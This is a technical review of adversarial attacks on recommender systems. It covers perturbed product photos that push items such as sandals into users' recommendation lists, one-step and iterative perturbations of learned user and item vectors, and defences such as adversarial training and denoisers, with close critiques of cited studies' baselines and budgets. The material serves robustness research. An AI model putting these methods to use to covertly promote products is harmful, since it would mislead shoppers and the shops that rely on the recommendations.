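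The most detailed evidence on category attacks comes from Anelli and colleagues. They disguised sandals as running shoes on Amazon Men, T-shirts as brassieres on Amazon Women, and suits as trench coats on Tradesy, a marketplace for second-hand fashion. Before the attacks, the target categories filled three to five times as many places in recommendation lists as the disguised ones. The researchers used budgets of 4 and 8 brightness levels and trained a new recommender on the altered photos after each attack.

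PGD took ten steps of ε/6 from a random start, so it could move each pixel value by at most 1.67ε. Some values may need to move up to 2ε to reach the limit, so about one in six would stop short even if the gradient never changed sign. Longer steps might have made PGD somewhat stronger.

The category hit ratios in their tables are most likely average numbers of attacked products per list, not percentages as suggested earlier. The values for top-50 lists are typically about 2.5 times those for top-20 lists, as expected for counts, since the lists are 2.5 times as long. Merra, whose thesis covers the same experiments, also interprets a value of 1.31 as at least one suit per list. Dividing by the list length gives the share of places, so 0.64 sandals in a top-20 list is 3.2%. Comparisons between attacks are the same under either interpretation.

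### Promotion continues after the label has changed

These are the results for Amazon Men with an undefended extractor. The last two columns give the average number of sandals in a user's top 20.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Feature loss (thousandths) | Sandals, VBPR | Sandals, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 65 | 14.1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 87 | 36.3 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
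| PGD, ε = 4 | 97 | 36.9 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 100 | 135.0 | 1.57 | 2.13 |

When the budget doubles, PGD's success rate rises by only three percentage points, because it is already near its maximum. But the number of sandals in VBPR's lists rises by almost half, and the number in AMR's lists more than doubles. At ε = 8, PGD puts an average of 5.3 sandals in AMR's top-50 lists. Before any attack, running shoes, the popular category that the attack imitates, held an average of 4.8 places in the lists across all the recommenders and extractors in the study.

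FGSM at ε = 8 makes the classifier mislabel 87% of the sandals, yet both recommenders show slightly fewer of them than before the attack. Differences this small may come from retraining rather than from the changed photos. Under the same attack, a measure that gives more weight to places near the top of the list rises from 0.029 to 0.034 for VBPR, so the remaining sandals rank somewhat higher, but it falls from 0.020 to 0.014 for AMR.

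The other data sets show the same advantage for PGD. The figures are again average numbers of attacked products in the top 20.

| Data set and recommender | No attack | FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Women, VBPR | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.70 |
| Tradesy, AMR | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.60 |

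On Tradesy, PGD makes the classifier label every suit as a trench coat at both budgets, so the success rate can't explain why the larger budget promotes suits further. FGSM also promotes suits, and more so at the larger budget, so it doesn't always fail as it did on Amazon Men. But in all five combinations of data set and recommender in these two tables, PGD at ε = 4 promotes products more than FGSM does at twice that budget.

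Promotion can continue after the classifier labels a photo as a running shoe, because the photo's features can still become more like those of running shoes. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which failed to promote sandals under VBPR, used a setting that doesn't reward changing the photo further once its label has changed.

PGD promotes items further than FGSM with less visible changes. Merra measured visibility with LPIPS, the network-based similarity metric described earlier. At ε = 8, FGSM's changes scored about 2.5 times as high as PGD's on both Amazon data sets. PGD also has little effect on the overall quality of recommendations, so a shop that monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the attack. On Amazon Men, Anelli and colleagues found that PGD at ε = 8 lowered the share of users whose held-out purchase appeared in the top 20 from 1.27% to 1.26% for VBPR, and from 3.30% to 3.16%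 for AMR.

### Does feature loss explain promotion?

Anelli and colleagues conclude that promotion depends more on how far the features move than on whether the label changes. As evidence, they compare how much the results for VBPR on Amazon Men vary between attacks. With the ordinary extractor, the standard deviation is 0.395 for the number of sandals in the top 20 and 0.0441 for feature loss. With extractors trained to resist attacks, these fall to 0.026 and 0.0011. This fits their explanation, but it mainly shows that attacks differ little in their effects when they hardly change the features.

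Feature loss is a mean of squares, so its square root better reflects how far the features move. When the budget doubles, PGD's feature loss on Amazon Men rises by a factor of 3.7, so the features move about 1.9 times as far. They move 2.2 times as far on Amazon Women and 1.8 times as far on Tradesy. With FGSM, the distance grows only 1.5 to 1.6 times on the three data sets. The extra budget therefore moves the features less under FGSM, as one would expect, because FGSM computes the gradient only once.

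Comparing FGSM at ε = 8 with PGD at ε = 4 tests more directly whether feature distance alone determines promotion, because their feature losses on Amazon Men are almost equal, at 36.3 and 36.9. PGD still promotes sandals more. VBPR's lists contain 1.09 sandals under PGD and 0.61 under FGSM, and AMR's contain 0.81 and 0.31. The direction in which the features move must therefore matter too.

The change in VBPR's score can depend heavily on the direction in which the features move. By the limit given earlier, if the recommender stays fixed and the user's weight vector w_u again has length 0.5, a feature loss of 36.9 thousandths can raise the score by at most 4.3, which happens only if the features move exactly along w_u. At a cosine of 0.1 between the movement and w_u, the score would rise by only 0.43. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute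 value, which would change the score by about 0.1, up or down.

PGD may find a better direction because it recomputes the gradient and keeps moving the photo towards the popular category. FGSM's single step can move the features just as far, but with more of the movement in directions that hardly affect users' scores. The success rates fit this explanation, since at the same distance the classifier mislabels 97% of the photos altered by PGD and 87% of those altered by FGSM. Retraining complicates the explanation because w_u also changes when the recommender learns from the altered photos.

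Whether the attack stops once the label has changed also matters. Anelli and colleagues describe PGD as stopping then, but their feature losses suggest that it kept going. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed 89% of the sandals' labels with a feature loss of 20.5, while PGD at ε = 8 reached 135.0. Stopping early saves computation without making an attack on a classifier less successful, but it could lose much of the benefit of a larger budget when the goal is to promote an item.

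### Where PGD's lead disappears

Attacks barely affect the third recommender that Anelli and colleagues tested, a general-purpose model called a factorization machine. On Amazon Men, its top-20 lists contain an average of 0.49 sandals without an attack and, at ε = 8, 0.51 under FGSM and 0.50 under PGD. Across all data sets and extractors, the most effective attack changes the number of promoted products by an average of 9%, compared with 127% for VBPR. Anelli and colleagues explain that the software they used was not designed for thousands of continuous image features.

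This resistance has little practical value, because the model seems to have learned almost nothing about customers' tastes. Its top-20 lists contain a user's held-out purchase 0.27% of the time, which is no better than choosing 20 of the 7,371 products at random. An attacker can't gain much by changing photos if the recommender hardly uses them.

Merra's thesis reports promotion results at ε = 4 for the same three data sets, with slightly different figures, and adds two recommenders. ACF learns what a customer likes from photos of their past choices. DVBPR trains its own image network together with the rest of the recommender. The table lists the cases where PGD has no clear advantage, using only figures from the thesis.

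| Recommender and data set | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR, Amazon Women | 0.99 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| ACF, Amazon Men | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ACF, Amazon Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ACF, Tradesy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| DVBPR, Amazon Men | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| DVBPR, Amazon Women | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| DVBPR, Tradesy | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

For AMR on Amazon Women, FGSM promotes the T-shirts further than PGD does, even though it changes the labels of only 18% of them, compared with 85% for PGD, and its feature loss is about a third as large. This result is the hardest to explain. The Carlini-Wagner attack also raises the count, to 1.38, so part of the increase may come from retraining and not from anything specific to one attack.

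ACF's stability probably follows from how it uses photos. In the formula that Merra gives, an item's own photo does not directly enter its score. Photos affect the model's description of each user, which draws on the products that user has already chosen. A new photo of a sandal can therefore change the description of people who bought that sandal, but it can't directly raise the sandal's score for everyone else. No budget is likely to help an attacker much against such a model.

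For DVBPR, the attacker computes the perturbations on ResNet-50, a different network from the one the recommender uses. PGD does worse than FGSM on all three data sets and leaves the products less visible than without an attack. This resembles the transfer results for image classifiers, where FGSM often beats plain iterative attacks.

### Extractors trained to resist attacks

Anelli and colleagues also replaced the ordinary extractor with ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained at ε = 4. Here are the results on Amazon Men for one of these networks.

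| Attack | Success rate (%) | Feature loss (thousandths) | Sandals, VBPR | Sandals, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 18 | 0.033 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 24 | 0.266 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 18 | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 24 | 0.280 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

FGSM and PGD are nearly equal at both budgets, which fits the flatter loss of adversarially trained networks. As with classifiers, the protection weakens beyond the training budget. Doubling the budget raises the feature loss about eightfold, whereas a linear extractor's loss would only quadruple. Even at the larger budget, the loss is about one-fiftieth of what FGSM causes in the ordinary extractor at ε = 4.

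VBPR's lists nevertheless contain twice as many sandals after every attack as before. Anelli and colleagues therefore conclude that robust extractors do not protect the recommender. But a promotion effect should depend at least somewhat on the size of the change, and raising the feature loss eightfold leaves the number of sandals almost the same.

Other figures suggest that the problem lies in the comparison with the unattacked recommender. With this extractor, VBPR's top 20 contains the held-out purchase for 1.93% of users before the attack but only 1.29% after PGD at ε = 8, a large drop for tiny changes to the photos of one category. Unattacked VBPR with the ordinary extractor reaches 1.27%, about the same as the attacked version. The difference is even larger for AMR, whose lists cover 224 different products before the attack and 1,496 after it. Unattacked AMR with the ordinary extractor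 covers 1,586.

The unattacked and attacked versions may therefore differ in some other part of their training. Random variation between training runs is a less likely explanation, because the attacked versions closely resemble one another. If the baseline is unsuitable, the apparent doubling is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Comparing the attacked versions with one another is safer, and shows no benefit from a larger budget or more steps, as expected if the robust extractor blocked most of the attack.

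The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed L∞ budget, is slightly more effective on this extractor, with a success rate of 48%, a feature loss of 2.8 and 0.67 sandals per VBPR list. This small gain suggests that a stronger attack might still promote products despite the defence.

### One step is often enough to raise a score

A category attack raises the score indirectly, by changing the classifier's input. Merra compared this approach with attacks that follow the gradient of the score itself. He kept the recommender fixed, so retraining couldn't affect the results, and tested the attacks on 20 products from each of three data sets: Amazon Boys & Girls, Amazon Men and Pinterest.

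The category attack moves the photo towards a popular class (running shoes on Amazon and "website" on Pinterest). The sign attack moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the score. The insider attack adds the raw gradient of the score to the pixels and clips the total change to ε. The table gives the prediction shift (the average change in score) after one step at ε = 4.

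| Data set and recommender | Category attack | Insider attack | Sign attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys & Girls, VBPR | −0.14 | 0.83 | 1.85 |
| Boys & Girls, AMR | 0.46 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Amazon Men, VBPR | −0.11 | 2.22 | 2.24 |
| Amazon Men, AMR | −0.08 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| Pinterest, VBPR | 0.48 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Pinterest, AMR | 0.72 | 1.31 | 1.28 |

With one step, the category attack is the same as targeted FGSM, and it lowers the average score in three of the six cases. The sign attack also takes one step within the same budget, but it raises the score by at least 1.28 in every case. One step can therefore be enough to promote a product, and FGSM's poor results on Amazon Men may have more to do with targeting a category instead of the score. However, both score attacks require access to the recommender.

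A higher average score does not guarantee more recommendations. For AMR on Boys & Girls, the attacked products appear in top-50 lists 81% less often after the sign attack, although their average score rises. For AMR on Amazon Men, the category attack slightly lowers the average score, but the products appear in top-50 lists 57 times as often. The average doesn't show whether scores rose for the users who already ranked the product near the top. The 57-fold increase probably also reflects a starting value close to zero, and 20 products are a small sample.

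### What happens when the insider attack takes more steps

Merra then varied the insider attack's budget (4, 8 and 16 levels) and its number of steps (1, 4 and 8). Larger budgets and more steps generally raised scores further. For VBPR on Boys & Girls, the prediction shift rose from about 1 to more than 3.

This sweep does not cleanly separate the effects of budget and steps, because the insider attack uses the raw gradient. If every gradient entry is smaller than 4 levels, a single step is never clipped and produces the same photo at all three budgets. If the entry for one pixel stays at 0.5 levels, eight steps move that pixel by 4 levels. More steps can therefore help by letting pixels move further, even if the direction never improves. The sign attack avoids this problem by using steps of 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so its total reach is always 2.5ε.

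The one-step results roughly show when the budget limits the insider attack. Clipping reduces every gradient entry larger than ε to a change of exactly ε, so the insider attack matches the sign attack on those pixels. For VBPR on Amazon Men, the two attacks raise scores by almost the same amount, 2.22 and 2.24, so clipping probably affects most of the pixels that matter. On Boys & Girls, the insider attack raises VBPR's scores by less than half as much as the sign attack. Many of its pixels probably change by much less than 4 levels, which leaves more room for extra steps to help.

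AMR on Pinterest is the exception to the general rise, as stronger settings make the attack less effective. Merra suggests that AMR's adversarial training may be the reason. But the highest score within reach can't fall as the budget grows, so the decline must come from the attack failing to find photos that work, perhaps because large raw-gradient steps overshoot. The decline therefore doesn't show that AMR is safer at larger budgets.

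### A smaller gap across four budgets

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between FGSM and PGD in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. They ran category attacks with both methods against VBPR on Amazon Men, at budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels, and measured prediction shift without retraining the recommender. They also tested a defence that passes each photo through a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations.

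| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.57 | 3.98 | 6.38 | 10.57 |
| PGD | 3.13 | 4.24 | 7.37 | 11.67 |
| FGSM, with denoiser | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| PGD, with denoiser | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.58 |

Without the denoiser, both attacks keep raising scores up to the largest budget. Doubling the budget multiplies the score shift by about 1.6 on average, so the shift grows somewhat less than proportionally. PGD leads at every budget, but only by 6% to 22%.

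The choice of measure is probably one reason this lead is so much smaller than the one Anelli and colleagues found. Prediction shift also counts increases that are too small to change a top-20 list. Suppose the attacked products' scores fall short of the top 20 by an average of 5 points, and these gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An attack that raises every score by 2.57 brings 0.8% of the products into the list. Raising every score by 3.13, which is 22% more, brings in 3.1%, about four times as many.

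The same effect may explain why promotion sometimes grows faster than the change in the features. On Amazon Men, doubling PGD's budget moved the features about twice as far but roughly quadrupled the number of extra sandals in AMR's lists, from 0.42 to 1.74. If many products are just below the cutoff, a small further increase in score can bring many of them into the list.

Yin and colleagues also found a wide gap between FGSM and PGD when they measured position in the list. They ran untargeted versions of both attacks, which try to make the recommender rank the wrong products first. For each user, VBPR ranked one held-out purchase among 100 random products from Amazon Men. The purchase appeared in the top 20 for 56% of users without an attack, 23% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD. These attacks have a different aim, so the comparison supports the explanation only indirectly.

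The studies also disagree about whether a one-step category attack works. At ε = 4 on Amazon Men, it raises VBPR's average score by 2.57 in one study and lowers it by 0.11 in Merra's. The two versions of the data set contain different numbers of users and products, and the VBPR models use different score formulas. Their score scales may also differ, but that can't explain why the changes have opposite signs.

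The results also conflict on which kind of attack is stronger. Yin and colleagues found that the insider attack raises scores by 1.24 at ε = 4 and 7.13 at ε = 32, less than either category attack. If both target the same products within the same budget, the best possible attack on the score must raise it at least as much as an attack on the label. So if the comparison is fair, their insider attack probably fell well short of the largest possible gain.

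### Denoising reopens the gap

The denoiser lowers both attacks' prediction shifts by at least 86%, but it works better against FGSM. PGD's shift is at most 22% larger than FGSM's without the denoiser, and 93% to 200% larger with it. Yin and colleagues trained the denoiser for about ten epochs on clean and FGSM images, then added PGD images for only three more. Like a classifier trained on FGSM images, it may therefore have learned to handle one-step perturbations better than iterative ones.

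Merra trained a different denoiser on images from the sign attack and the insider attack, with one, four and eight steps. For VBPR on Boys & Girls, the denoiser kept the insider attack's prediction shift below 1 at every budget and number of steps, while the strongest settings without it produced shifts above 3. The denoiser reduced accuracy most on Pinterest, where the share of users whose held-out image appeared in VBPR's top 20 fell from 6.0% to 4.8%.

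These results probably overstate how well denoising would work against an attacker who knows about it. Merra prepared the attacked photos before passing them through the denoiser, and Yin and colleagues appear to have done the same. An attacker with a copy of the denoiser could include it when computing the gradient and look for perturbations that still work after denoising. Extra steps and a larger budget could then again promote products much further.

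## What happens when a recommender's learned vectors are perturbed instead of its images?

Many recommenders use no photos, so researchers test their stability by changing the vectors these systems have learned for users and items. These perturbations make recommendations worse for everyone, whereas the altered photos described earlier promote particular items. The test measures how small a change is enough to do this damage. The main comparison of one-step and iterative perturbations measures their budgets in different norms, so the budgets can't be compared directly, even though the iterative perturbations seem to need only a fifth as much.

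### Why researchers perturb the vectors

Matrix factorization gives each user u a vector p_u and each item i a vector q_i, and scores the pair as p_u·q_i. This is VBPR without the photos and the separate popularity terms. BPR-MF trains these vectors with VBPR's loss, which compares an item i that the user chose with an item j that the user did not choose.

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, asked whether such a model has weaknesses like those of image classifiers. Its only inputs are the identities of a user and an item, which can't be changed slightly because replacing one user with another gives a different person with different tastes. The researchers therefore perturbed the vectors with a single step along the gradient of the loss, limiting the change to each vector to an L2 length of ε.

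Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) later extended the test to several steps in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*. They are concerned with the shifts in vectors that occur when a shop updates its system with new users or products, and stress that they do not have in mind an intruder who edits the vectors. A small shift should not ruin the recommendations. Merra classes perturbations of the vectors as attacks on availability, which make a system useless, and promotion as an attack on integrity.

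Both teams measured the damage with nDCG, which is higher when a recommender ranks a user's held-out item closer to the top. If the item is in the list at rank r, the user's score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. If the item is not in the list, the score is 0.

On Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, He et al. found that random changes of length ε = 0.4 lowered nDCG by 1.6%, while adversarial changes of the same length lowered it by 21.2%. At ε = 1, adversarial changes lowered nDCG by 55.4%, although the model's accuracy at ordering pairs from the training data fell by only 5.1%. A small drop in pairwise accuracy can lower nDCG this much because the catalogue is so large. If an item falls behind another 5% of Gowalla's 52,400 places, it drops by about 2,600 ranks, far out of any top-100 list.

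### Adversarial training against a single step

Adversarial personalized ranking (APR), the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, adds the loss on the perturbed vectors to the ordinary loss. AMR later applied the same scheme to image features. He and colleagues first trained BPR-MF, then continued training with APR at ε = 0.5. The table shows the percentage of its nDCG that each model loses under a one-step perturbation.

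| Data set | Training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | BPR | 22.1 | 42.7 | 63.8 |
| | APR | 4.7 | 12.5 | 31.0 |
| Pinterest | BPR | 9.5 | 25.1 | 55.7 |
| | APR | 2.6 | 7.2 | 23.4 |
| Gowalla | BPR | 26.3 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| | APR | 2.9 | 13.2 | 29.2 |

APR reduces the damage at every budget, but it protects less well beyond the budget used in training, as also happens with image classifiers. When the budget doubles from 0.5 to 1, the loss grows 1.9 to 2.6 times with ordinary training and 2.7 to 4.6 times with APR. Training at a larger budget is not a simple solution, because accuracy without perturbation drops sharply when the training budget exceeds 1.

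Some of the apparent protection may come from longer vectors. If all of a model's vectors double in length, every score becomes four times as large and the recommendations stay the same, but a perturbation of length 0.5 is half as large relative to the vectors. He and colleagues found that APR lengthens the vectors. They point out that lengthening alone would not improve recommendations, whereas APR raised accuracy by 11.2% on average, so training must also have changed the vectors in more useful ways. It is still unclear how much of the protection is due to length, and measuring ε as a share of each vector's length would help to find out.

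Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* that APR also has the drawback of favouring popular items more strongly than ordinary BPR training does. Popular items often appear as the chosen item in a training pair, but the other item is drawn evenly from the catalogue, so training raises popular items' scores more often than it lowers them. Ordinary BPR training nearly stops changing the vectors once it ranks most pairs correctly, but APR keeps making large changes because the perturbation keeps producing new errors, and so it continues to raise popular items' scores.

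### Why a single step is not the best perturbation

AMR's attack changes only the item features, so for one pair of items a single step is already the worst case. When the user's vector changes too, this is no longer true. Write p for the user's vector and d for q_i − q_j, so that p·d is the chosen item's lead over the other one. If the user's vector changes by a, and the difference between the items' vectors changes by b, the lead becomes

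(p + a)·(d + b) = p·d + a·d + p·b + a·b

The gradient at the original vectors accounts for a·d and p·b, but not for the product a·b. A single step moves the user's vector by ε against d, and the two items' vectors by ε each in opposite directions along p. The new lead is

p·d − ε(‖d‖ + 2‖p‖) + 2ε² cos(p, d)

If the recommender ranks the pair correctly, p·d and the cosine are both positive. The product term then raises the lead, undoing part of the attack.

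For example, let p = (1, 0), d = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.5. The lead starts at 0.6. One step lowers it to −0.6, whereas the linear estimate is −0.9. The best perturbation within the same limits lowers it to about −0.94. An attack can reach that value by recomputing the best direction for the items, then for the user, and then for the items again.

Recomputing the gradient also helps because the weight of each training pair can change during an attack. Each vector appears in many pairs, and the loss weights each pair by 1 − σ(lead), which is close to zero when the lead is large. On an Amazon data set, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues found that after a few rounds of training this weight was below 0.01 for more than 85% of pairs, which means their leads were above 4.6. Those pairs hardly affect the direction of a single step, but an iterative attack can start to work on them once their leads have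 shrunk.

More steps should therefore strengthen the attack even when the perturbations are equally long. How much stronger it gets depends on the trained vectors, so it can't be determined from the algebra alone.

### One step against twenty-five

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues tested BPR-MF and its APR-trained version, which they call AMF, on LastFM and MovieLens. Both models used vectors of 64 numbers. LastFM contains 2,847 users' listening records for 33,164 items, and MovieLens contains 6,040 users' ratings of 3,706 films. They measured nDCG on top-10 lists. BIM and PGD used steps of size ε/4.

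On LastFM at ε = 0.5, a one-step attack lowered BPR-MF's nDCG from 0.2033 to 0.1216. PGD lowered it to 0.0080 with 25 steps and to 0.0051 with 50. The table shows nDCG at this budget for both data sets. The BIM and PGD columns combine results for different numbers of steps.

| Data set and model | No perturbation | One step | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR-MF | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
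| LastFM, AMF | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1010 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens, BPR-MF | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0174 | 0.0172 |
| MovieLens, AMF | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0228 | 0.0231 |

The iterative perturbations do far more damage in all four cases, and PGD's random start makes hardly any difference. Anelli and colleagues suggest that BPR is less sensitive to the starting point because its gradients depend on differences between pairs of items.

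A single step removes 40% of the original nDCG and 25 PGD steps remove 96%, so PGD does 2.4 times as much damage. The paper describes PGD's impact as about 15 times as strong, but that is the ratio of the nDCG left after each attack, 0.1216 after the single step and 0.0080 after PGD.

They also report that BPR-MF performs much like a random recommender after about 25 steps. But the perturbed model's nDCG of 0.0080 is nearly 60 times the 0.00014 or so expected from a random ranking of LastFM's items, so it has kept some of what it learned about users' tastes, even if the two may look alike on a plot.

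Over the first 25 BIM steps on LastFM, the number of different items across all users' recommendation lists rises from 6,220 to 10,928. With many more steps, it falls to 1,948, as the model recommends the same few unsuitable items to everyone.

*MSAP*, a shorter version the team published in 2021, also reports the damage after 150 steps by item popularity. On MovieLens, BIM lowers BPR-MF's nDCG from 0.300 to 0.167 for the most popular quarter of films, and to almost zero for the other three quarters. Less popular films have few ratings, and the perturbation removes nearly all of the model's ability to recommend them to the right people.

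### Was the iterative perturbation simply larger?

Anelli and colleagues also varied the budget of the iterative attacks on LastFM, running each for 25 steps. At ε of about 0.1, BIM and PGD did as much damage as a single-step attack did at ε = 0.5. Both versions of the paper conclude that iterative perturbations need only a fifth of the budget to do the same damage.

The equations do not support that reading. The single step changes each vector by an L2 length of exactly ε. With gₜ for the gradient at step t, the iterative rule is

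Δₜ₊₁ = Clip(Δₜ + (ε/4) · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂)

where Clip limits each of the 64 entries to the interval from −ε to ε. The single step thus has an L2 budget and the iterative attack an L∞ budget. A vector with all 64 entries at the limit has an L2 length of 8ε.

Each iterative step has an L2 length of ε/4, so four steps can cover ε and 25 steps can cover 6.25ε. The table shows the largest perturbation each attack can produce starting from the learned vectors. The last column is the root mean square change per entry.

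| Attack | Largest L2 length | Change per entry |
|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 25 steps, ε = 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.078 |
| 25 steps, ε = 0.5 | 3.125 | 0.39 |

With a nominal budget one-fifth as large, the iterative perturbation can be up to 25% longer than the single step. It reaches that length only if all 25 steps point the same way and no entry hits its limit. If all the steps follow one typical random direction, clipping reduces the largest entries. The perturbation is then about 5.1ε long, or 0.51 at ε = 0.1, which is almost exactly the length of the single step that did the same damage.

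PGD's random start can add more length. If PGD draws each starting entry uniformly at random between −ε and ε, the starting perturbation alone has a length of about 4.6ε. Most of that length does little harm because it is random, but the final perturbation can be longer than 6.25ε.

Results from He and colleagues also suggest that the length of the perturbation matters a great deal. A single step at ε = 2 removed 56% to 78% of BPR-MF's nDCG on their three data sets. The 25-step perturbation that removed 96% on LastFM could have a length of up to 3.1, over 50% more than the single step's. A single step of that length might have done much of the same damage. This evidence is indirect because the two experiments used different data sets and recommendation lists of different lengths.

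The actual iterative perturbations may be much shorter than these limits. If the gradient keeps changing direction, successive steps partly cancel, and more of the attack's success comes from finding a better direction. Neither version of the paper reports the perturbations' lengths, so it is unclear how much of the fivefold figure is due to a better direction and how much to a larger perturbation.

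The mismatch also affects the results for AMF. On LastFM, its nDCG falls from 0.2421 to 0.2147 after one step, 0.1448 after 20 PGD steps and 0.1106 after 50. Anelli and colleagues explain that APR was designed to protect against single-step perturbations. But 20 steps at ε = 0.5 can add up to a perturbation of length 2.5, five times the budget He and colleagues recommend for training. AMF may therefore be failing because of the perturbation's size rather than the number of steps. Adversarial training does help, since AMF keeps 46% of its nDCG after 50 steps while BPR-MF keeps 2.5%.

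### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would keep every iterative perturbation inside the L2 ball that limits the single step. After each step, if a vector's total change is longer than ε, the attack would scale it back:

Δ ← ε · Δ / ‖Δ‖₂

PGD's random start would have to lie in the same ball. Both attacks should run at every budget. Anelli and colleagues instead compared iterative attacks at a range of budgets with a single-step attack at one budget. Both attacks should also compute the gradient from the same training pairs, because BPR draws the unchosen items at random. Alternatively, the test could use an L∞ budget throughout, with FGSM's usual sign step as the single step.

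A quicker check would be to record the L2 length of each vector's change after 25 steps and give the single step those same lengths. If the single step then did nearly as much damage, most of the 25-step attack's reported advantage would come from making larger changes. The check could start from the team's public code, listed on GitHub's *msap* page.

Step size also matters. Elliot, a software framework for recommender experiments, offers both kinds of perturbation for AMF. Its default step is 2.5ε/T for T steps, so the steps add up to 2.5ε instead of 6.25ε. The sample settings in its documentation override this default with 20 steps of 0.00001 at a budget of 0.1, which add up to only 0.0002, one five-hundredth of the single step's length. Anyone who copied these settings would probably conclude that iterative perturbations do almost nothing.

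Later work has mostly developed defences. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) applies He and colleagues' test to UltraGCN, another recommender based on user and item vectors. It replaces the usual penalty on long vectors with one that focuses on the largest, which makes the model more robust to moderate and large perturbations. *DrEM* (2026) criticises APR for giving every user the same budget, which may harm users whose recommendations are already stable and protect vulnerable ones too little. It describes a method, VAT, that adapts the budget to each user. These studies don't examine whether many steps do more damage than one step of the same length.

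### Does denser data protect a recommender?

Density is the share of all possible user-item pairs that have an interaction in the data. It is about 4.5% for MovieLens and 1% for LastFM, and the perturbations did more damage on LastFM. To study the link between density and damage more closely, Anelli and colleagues made ten smaller versions of each data set by removing users and items with fewer than k interactions, for values of k from 10 to 100. Higher values of k give denser data.

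In the MovieLens versions, PGD removed 43.79% of BPR-MF's nDCG at a density of 0.0507 and 28.90% at 0.1387. These losses differ by about 15 percentage points, but the line the researchers fitted to all the versions has a slope of −96.1, which predicts a difference of only about 8.5 points over that range. For AMF the slope is only −3.65, so density makes almost no difference.

Anelli and colleagues suggest that users and items depend more on one another in dense data, which makes the model more stable. But removing rarely rated films also shrinks the catalogue, and they found that perturbations do less damage to models trained on smaller data sets. In a smaller catalogue, a held-out film that loses the same share of its comparisons falls fewer places and is more likely to stay in the top ten. The remaining films are also more popular, and popular films kept far more of their nDCG in the breakdown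 by popularity. Isolating the effect of density would require keeping the same users and films and removing only some of their ratings.
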